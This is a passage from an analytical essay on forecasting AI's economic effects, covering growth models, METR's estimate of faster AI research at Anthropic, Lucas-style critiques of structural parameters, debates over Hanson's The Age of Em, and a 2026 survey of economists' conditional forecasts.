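| 20 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 1% | 1.4% |

If AI took over half of the remaining slow tasks in year 20, growth would jump back to about 16%. The result depends both on how quickly machines take over new tasks and on how quickly they improve at old ones. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that growth can be steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year.

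*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a model of this kind to American history. In its main forecast, automation speeds up growth, but so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher in 2060. This forecast is a good estimate if machines take over tasks much as they did in the past, but it is less informative if AI learns the slow tasks within a few years.

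AI is improving fastest where a computer can check the answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, updated its measurements in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. Choosing a research direction may therefore remain slow for longer than writing code, though these results cover only a few tasks.

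### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed ways to tell whether an economy is approaching explosive growth. He reasoned that if information technology can readily replace other inputs, its share of the economy should rise as it gets cheaper. Capital's share of income should also rise, and productivity growth should speed up.

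Most of the tests were negative. Productivity growth had not accelerated, and consumers had not shifted their spending strongly towards information goods. Capital's share of income and the share of information technology in capital had been rising, but at those rates the economy was many decades away from explosive growth.

These tests are useful because they check the model's assumptions, not just whether growth has changed. But Nordhaus used data from before today's AI, when computers could not do most mental work. His results are good evidence that ordinary computing was not leading to explosive growth. We can't infer from them what AI that can replace most workers would do, and extrapolating the old trends in capital shares means assuming that AI's abilities will improve only gradually.

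### Faster AI research at Anthropic

We can now compare the part of the theory about research with some direct evidence. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details.

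| Comparison | Speed of progress, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress at the time, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of it.

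Readers can't check much of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An outside assessment based on internal data is still better evidence than a company's own account.

The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

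Doubling the speed of progress requires far more than doubling the speed of researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

Developers improve AI by using more computing power for training and by finding better methods. If each source supplied half of past progress and only methods now improve faster, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs have equal weight and computing power grows only at its old rate, improving methods three times as fast requires nine times as much research work. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the faster improvement in methods, which requires four to nine times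 as much research work. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

The calculation depends heavily on the equal weights and on how readily researchers' work can replace computing power. A commenter discussing an analysis by Thomas Kwa describes the opposite extreme, in which every piece of code needs a fixed amount of work other than coding. If that other work takes half of a programmer's time, even instant coding can at most double the amount of code.

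In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Cheryl Wu and Parker Whitfill (2025) used data from four AI companies to try to measure how well researchers can replace computing power. The two are good substitutes in one version of their model, but are needed in almost fixed proportions in a version that accounts for the growing size of experiments. The data were too limited to settle which version is right.

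Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck theory, in which faster researchers achieve little without extra computing power, but adds that a shortage of computing power could still limit progress later. This seems right to me if METR is roughly correct in attributing the doubling to AI. Using a given number of chips well takes some research work, so AI can help a lot before chips become the main constraint.

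### Google's different answer

A month earlier, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) came to a different conclusion about the company's own research. It found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development while people remained involved, and that the process as a whole had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

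The companies may really differ, since one may have better models for research or more spare computing power for experiments. The measurements may also differ. Google reported a steady rise on its own index of capabilities, while METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with an earlier period that may have been unusually slow.

Google's public position has since become harder to interpret. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the company's AI laboratory, called recursive self-improvement (using AI to help build better AI) a major factor in its growing capabilities. AI may have begun to help more since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing useful assistance that did not measurably change the overall rate. A safety report with defined measurements is better evidence of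 the size of the effect than a remark in an interview.

Even if the rate of AI progress clearly doubled at every company, that would not show that growth is explosive, because the rate could double once and then hold steady, or it could keep doubling. For it to keep doubling without more computing power, each improvement in AI must add enough research ability to make the next one come sooner. Davidson thinks the new evidence makes this more likely but that it "could go either way". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

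AI research can also speed up without economic growth speeding up as much. AI companies could make ten years of progress in five while hospitals, builders and factories changed at their old pace. National output would then grow faster mainly through the tasks that AI was already allowed and able to do.

### Whether steady growth is evidence against acceleration

American output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, with interruptions such as the Depression. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during that time, and none raised the long-run rate. That makes 2% a strong baseline for any growth forecast about a technology that does only part of the economy's work.

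A century of steady growth is much weaker evidence about machines that can do all human work. In the model above, growth stays moderate because people remain necessary and their number does not rise with investment. A forecaster who believes the model would expect steady growth before full automation and accelerating growth after it. Someone who thinks growth can never accelerate would also expect steady growth so far, so the past century does not show which of them is right.

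Machines took over most farm work and much factory work in the twentieth century, yet growth did not speed up in proportion. This suggests that tasks are poor substitutes for each other, and it is a good reason to doubt that automating 80% of work would by itself bring explosive growth, as the simple model predicts. This history is weaker evidence about automating the last 20%, because slow tasks can hold back an economy only while some of them remain.

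A longer record is not a safer guide. Keynes observed that living standards in civilised countries had changed little in the 4,000 years before 1700. A forecaster who extrapolated from that record in 1700 would have been right for several decades and then badly wrong, because people began to accumulate capital and inventions faster than ever before. Such changes are rare, so a forecaster needs strong evidence to expect one in a particular decade. The best evidence would be signs that the steps in the model are happening, such as AI taking over slow tasks, capital's share of income rising quickly and investment in computing continuing to grow as AI gets cheaper.

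## Conditional forecasts outside past experience

Growth models depend on estimates of how readily machines replace people and how fast ideas get harder to find. Economists made those estimates in economies where people did most of the work. They have argued since the 1940s about when it is valid to apply such estimates to a different kind of economy.

### When a measured relation still holds

In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo compared economic relations to the workings of a car. A driver on a flat, dry road can measure the car's speed at each position of the accelerator and use the results to choose her speed. Her measurements no longer give the right speed once the road climbs or part of the engine wears out, but the laws of mechanics still apply. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the degree that it still holds when other parts of the system change.

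He also explained why a simple relation can fit the data for decades and then fail. A factor that could have a large effect may have had none so far because it never varied. For example, machines have been unable to do most jobs for as long as economists have had wage data. A statistician can leave that fact out of a wage equation without losing accuracy until it stops being true.

Jacob Marschak, who had co-written the Cowles study of atomic power, worked out in 1953 how much a forecaster needs to know. He used the example of a monopolist whose product the government taxes. Suppose the firm can sell *q* units at a price of $20 − $0.01 × *q*, each unit costs $4 to make, and the tax is *t* dollars a unit. The most profitable output is then

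*q* = (20 − 4 − *t*) ÷ 0.02 = 800 − 50*t*.

If the tax has varied between $1 and $3, a forecaster can see from the records that each extra dollar reduces output by 50 units. The forecaster can then predict the effect of a $2.50 tax without knowing anything about the firm's costs or customers.

If the tax has always been $2, the records show only that the firm makes 700 units. To forecast the effect of a $4 tax, someone has to find out how buyers respond to price. If the government instead abolishes the tax and caps the price at $10, a forecast based on the relation between tax and output wrongly predicts 800 units. The firm would sell 1,000, which a forecaster can work out only from the demand curve and the cost of production.

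Economists call numbers like these structural parameters, meaning they stay fixed when policy or technology changes. Marschak argued that a forecaster needs them only when a change goes beyond what the records contain. A slightly better drafting program is within the range of the records, like a tax of $2.50, but AI that can do all paid work is outside it, more like the price cap.

### When people change their behaviour

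A number can seem structural even though it depends on what people expect. Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) against the large statistical models of the time, which implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation.

One of his examples concerns how much people spend when their income rises. In a standard theory, they spend a fraction *k* of the income they expect to keep and save most of any windfall. The response that a statistician measures for each extra dollar of income is then

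*k* × variance of lasting income ÷ (variance of lasting income + variance of temporary income).

Suppose *k* is 0.9 and two-thirds of past variation in income was lasting. The measured response is then 60 cents per dollar, and forecasts that use it may be accurate for years. Then the government announces a $1,000 payment, and everyone knows whether it will be repeated. If savings earn 5%, a single payment adds only $50 a year to lasting income.

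| Payment | Extra spending in the first year, forecast from past data | Extra spending according to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 every year | $600 | $900 |
| $1,000 once | $600 | $45 |

People's tastes in this example have not changed, and *k* is still 0.9. The 60 cents was never structural, because it depended on the mix of lasting and temporary changes in income, which AI could alter. A programmer who gets a raise because AI makes her more productive would normally spend most of it, but if she expects AI to do her whole job in five years, she may save most of it.

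Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, but argued that this accuracy is no evidence of how reliably they can judge a new policy. Forecasters kept the models accurate by adjusting them. For example, if an equation's recent predictions had been too high, they lowered its new predictions by the average error. If a parameter drifts at random by about 1% a year, the typical error is 1% after one year, 5% after 25 years and 10% after a century, so a good record over one year doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast for 2050.

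Later tests found that ordinary changes in monetary policy often had too little effect on the measured relationships to matter. Lucas's argument is therefore a weak reason to distrust a forecast about slightly cheaper software, but a much stronger reason to distrust one about a change that would lead people to rethink their careers and savings.

### How far different claims travel

Some economic claims can hold through larger changes than others. The table starts with those that should hold through the most change. Arbitrage, buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, tends to close the price gap.

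| Kind of claim | Example | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting identity | Growth in output equals growth in hours worked plus growth in output per hour | Only mistakes in measurement |
| Arbitrage or cost limit | Employers won't pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work | Customers who prefer people, or laws that keep machines out |
| Measured elasticity | A 10% price cut raises sales of translation by 15% | Prices or products far from those in the data |
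| Norm or institution | Rich minorities keep their property | New laws, new values or a shift in power |

The claims that hold furthest outside past experience are also the least informative. An accounting identity can reveal that a forecast contradicts itself, but can't show whether people will work less. A cost limit gives the most a worker could earn, but doesn't predict the actual wage. Forecasting the size of an effect usually requires elasticities, and most of what people want to know about daily life in a changed economy depends on norms and institutions.

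Facts about human biology are hard to place in this order. *The Age of Em* cites research that mental work reduces performance by 0.1% a minute and rest restores it by 1% a minute. Hanson infers that ems will need breaks for about a tenth of the working day, according to *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex. That should apply to an exact copy of a human brain, but there is no reason to expect it of a language model.

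### The arithmetic of long chains

If a forecast has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With ten steps it is 11%. A forecast can therefore be more likely than not to contain a mistake even when each step is probably right.

Steps are rarely independent, though. Suppose there is a 70% chance that an em economy would work much like ours. If it would, each step is 95% likely to be right, and if it wouldn't, each step is only 45% likely to be right. Overall, each step still has an 80% chance of being right.

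| How the steps are related | All five right | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 0.03% |
| Linked as in the example | 55% | 1.5% |
| All right or all wrong together | 80% | 20% |

When the details of a forecast are positively correlated, they are more likely to be all correct or all wrong. A critic who multiplies their individual probabilities may therefore be too harsh. But a forecaster who gets five linked details right shouldn't count them as five separate successes.

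The 33% is the chance that the whole argument holds, which may be lower than the chance that its conclusion is true. For example, wages could fall to the cost of hardware even if nobody copies a brain. If the five claims are separate forecasts rather than steps in one argument, we should expect about four of them to be right.

Hanson claims to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, which is a claim of this second kind. He also claims at least 10% whether or not they hold. If the analysis is useless when they don't hold, the two figures imply roughly a one-in-three chance that the assumptions are right. The claims are modest, but "usefully inform" is too vague for anyone to score them.

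### From cheap copying to romance

Alexander was struck more by the amount of detail in Hanson's book, which includes two pages on how people of the future will swear, than by Hanson's confidence. The table traces one of the book's chains of reasoning from its economic premise to its social conclusion.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Anyone with hardware can copy an em cheaply | Assumed |
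| 2. Wages fall close to the cost of hardware | A cost limit, if many people's scans compete and the law allows copying |
| 3. Most ems are copies of a few very productive people | Employers' wish to get the most from each computer |
| 4. Copies of the same person form "copy clans" that handle finance, law and politics | An analogy with families and firms |
| 5. Clans shape their members' love lives | A guess that depends on step 4 |

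The first three steps of the chain stay within tested theory because they require only employers who want cheap, good work. Step 4 goes beyond it because it requires knowing how people would treat hundreds of exact copies of themselves, which nobody has observed. Families share money partly because they raise children together, which copies would have no need to do. In Alexander's illustration of step 5, a male em who wants to ask a female em out first looks up how often copies of her have said yes to copies of him.

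Some of the strange details are better supported than this. For example, suppose running an em at normal speed costs $100 a year, and an em has $10 in savings that earn 1% interest. At a thousandth of normal speed it needs only 10 cents a year, so it can retire and live on the interest indefinitely. The conclusion is simple arithmetic, and it holds as long as hardware prices don't rise and nobody destroys the computer.

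### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks the chain fails at step 3. In a 2016 Econlib post, he argued that the analysis depends on which people get copied, and that no standard academic theory covers this. He expects employers to choose docile, "robot-like" workers and enslave their copies, which would make nine-tenths or more of what Hanson describes wrong. He ranked Hanson against how tenured social scientists would do at the same task, putting him at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at least the 99th for the number of forecasts.

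Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about whether employers would use pain to make ems work. According to Econlib (2016), Hanson replied that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour, and that the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today. Caplan answered that the research Hanson relied on covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists built a bomb quickly even though they were not free to quit.

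Caplan has identified a real weakness, the same one Haavelmo described. Almost everyone in modern studies of motivation can leave their job, so the studies can't show what happens when nobody can. One Soviet project is weak evidence too, since its scientists also had patriotic reasons to work hard and a lot of money.

Caplan used his strongest language against Hanson's growth forecast. Hanson chose a doubling time of one month for the em economy, which would make output more than 4,000 times as large after a year. Caplan thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance of such growth, even if ems exist. He accused Hanson of "mechanically applying standard growth theory to an unprecedented situation" and listed zoning, natural resources and slow human workers among the possible bottlenecks. Hanson answered that someone could have made the same argument before farming or industry,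 both of which sped up growth enormously. Caplan replied that faster growth means overcoming more obstacles in less time.

Caplan is right that a doubling time of one month is implausibly precise and probably too short. The economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and every input that can't grow that fast would need a substitute. But odds of one in a million are also overconfident. If theory is unreliable in an economy nobody has seen, a near-certain judgement about what can't happen there is unreliable too.

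His last objection is that small risks accumulate over many generations. Hanson hopes that ems will let humans keep their property, but ems run so fast that about 100 of their generations could pass in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance of it happening within the year would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and could say little about what follows the year or two that his book covers.

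The 40% figure is calculated as if each generation's risk were independent. If the danger instead depends on something lasting, such as whether humans and ems share the same courts, a safe first generation makes a safe second one more likely, and the cumulative risk grows more slowly.

### Alexander's objections

Alexander liked the book but doubted that ems would stay human enough for its details to hold. Hanson allows for small changes to em minds, but Alexander expects employers to use such changes heavily, for example to suppress sexual desire or to keep workers focused as stimulants do. If employers suppressed sexual desire, the book's forecasts about em romance might not hold.

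Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that human habits exist because they are useful. He said that breaks raise productivity even in motivated workers, that mind-wandering helps people notice hidden problems, and that workers who ignore office politics often lose out to those who don't. He also said that Alexander accepted nearly all of the book's main claims and disagreed only about how likely and how desirable its world is.

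That reading seems too generous. If employers redesign minds, many of the book's conditional forecasts fail even though ems have arrived. The disagreement is about whether human psychology is structural in an em economy. In his reply, Hanson gives good reasons to expect some traits to survive, but he can't show which.

Alexander also questioned Hanson's evidence that detailed forecasting works. Hanson cites a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins as a success. Alexander counted its 28 predictions and judged only eight even somewhat correct. One failure was the prediction that the letters C, X and Q would disappear. Watkins probably expected this because the letters are inefficient, and Alexander thinks Hanson makes a similar mistake when he expects competition to produce ideal institutions. Alexander also doubted that ems would arrive before other AI, and so far he has been right.

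Nikola Danaylov, who interviewed Hanson for a podcast, objected more broadly that social science cannot justify forecasts about ethical and political choices, such as deleting ems who can't pay for storage. Hanson replied in *Is Social Science Extremist?* that this would rule out almost any social forecast, and that Danaylov seemed to object only to unpleasant ones. Hanson is right that people's choices are partly predictable. But laws about killing and property vary widely between societies, so a forecast about them needs more support than the fact that deletion would save money.

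The political scientist Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* praised the use of social science to think about the future but called the details "(amply) debatable".

### What economists forecast under stated AI scenarios

Until recently, nobody had asked many economists for numerical forecasts under a stated AI scenario. The Clark Center, which regularly polls leading American economists, had asked whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment. Most respondents agreed that it would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

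In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report numerical forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026, and it took respondents eight hours on average.

Each person forecast the American economy, first overall and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle nearly all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical work, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

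The table gives each group's median forecasts for around 2050, overall and if progress is rapid.

| Group | Growth in GDP a year: overall | If rapid | Adults working or seeking work: overall | If rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

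About 62% of American adults now work or look for work. The economists forecast a fall to 55%. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would cause roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million lost jobs, and that ageing and other trends would cause the rest. Economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth under rapid progress, up from 71% in 2023. These would be large changes, but the United States has seen similar figures before. No group expected economic growth close to the 30% a year that some writers on AI discuss.

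In the rapid scenario, economists expected output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year around 2050 and total output by 3.5%. Since total output is output per hour times hours worked, total hours must fall by about 0.5% a year, which fits their forecast of a shrinking workforce.

Economists expected labour's share of output in 2050 to be 45% under rapid progress and 50% overall. But the economy would be 25% larger in the rapid case, so workers as a group would earn about 13% more. With fewer people working, average pay would be almost a fifth higher. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but these economists were clearly not forecasting a world in which cheap machines set the wage for all human work.

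The wording of the condition allows this, because AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, and a machine that costs as much as a worker puts little pressure on wages. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so each respondent had to guess how AI would change over the following 20 years. Many assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics than the rapid scenario describes.

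When the economists explained why growth would stay moderate, they most often cited slow adoption, giving electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. But firms can rent AI without buying new machines. The survey also displayed past data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards the historical average.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, calls the participants "leading economists", but only two came from the group the researchers had picked for being well known. About 3% of invited experts completed the survey. Giving more weight to experienced and American economists changed the results little, but this weighting can't correct for differences in how interested people were in AI.

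### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

Forecasters can disagree because they expect different AI systems or because they expect the same systems to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing the variation in economists' forecasts into four parts.

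| Source of variation | Growth in 2030 | Share of adults in the workforce in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about effects, given the scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about effects, given the scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.2% |

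Most of the variation in the forecasts comes from the uncertainty each economist reports. The differences between economists come almost entirely from disagreement about AI's economic effects. They also disagree about how likely the rapid scenario is, with a quarter giving it less than 7% and another quarter 20% or more, but this hardly changes their economic forecasts.

Disagreement about the chance of rapid AI progress would change economists' growth forecasts more if they expected that progress to have larger effects. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.3% under rapid progress and 2.4% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other 25%. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.2 percentage points. If both expected growth of 30% under rapid progress, the same disagreement would separate their forecasts by 5.5 points.

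Cunningham may therefore be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth, while Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed. Some of the disagreement about effects may also come from unnoticed disagreement about AI itself, because two people can both choose "rapid" but imagine AI with different abilities. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters little, since most written explanations described similar abilities.

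A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than these respondents did, but its economic forecasts were much the same. Faster AI progress alone will probably not bring economists' forecasts closer to those of people who expect a transformation.

### Testing a forecast before its condition is met

Nobody can score Hanson's forecasts about ems until ems exist, just as nobody could test Herbert Simon's theory of full automation with the employment figures of 1985. This gives forecasters little reason to be careful, because a vivid forecast attracts attention now and may never be proved wrong. Scoring forecasts of AI's abilities, as Todd has done, shows how fast AI is approaching the conditions these forecasts assume, but it doesn't test the economics.

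Part of a theory can often be tested earlier. The best outcomes to test are those on which rival theories disagree strongly and which have few other causes. In the survey, economists expected AI to assist with 8% of American working hours in 2030 if progress is slow and 24% if it is rapid, a gap wide enough to be informative. Their forecasts for unemployment were 5% and 6%, a difference that a mild recession alone could produce.

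Suppose one theory gives an 80% chance that the price of routine translation will fall to no more than twice the cost of running the software by 2030, and a rival theory gives 30%. If it does, the odds in favour of the first theory over its rival rise by a factor of 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.7. Several such results in different industries would be strong evidence for the first theory, provided they don't all have the same cause.

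Evidence from a single industry can test a cost limit, because customers in that industry can compare a person with a machine regardless of what happens in other industries. It doesn't reliably test forecasts of total employment, because people who lose work in one industry may find it in another. A translator who loses work to software can become a nurse, but only while machines are worse than people at nursing.

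Even parts of *The Age of Em* can be tested this way, because companies already run many copies of the same AI model. If competition pushes the price of a model's work towards the cost of its hardware, and a few models do most of the work, that would support steps 2 and 3 of the chain. Steps 4 and 5 would still be untested, because they depend on how copied people would feel about one another.
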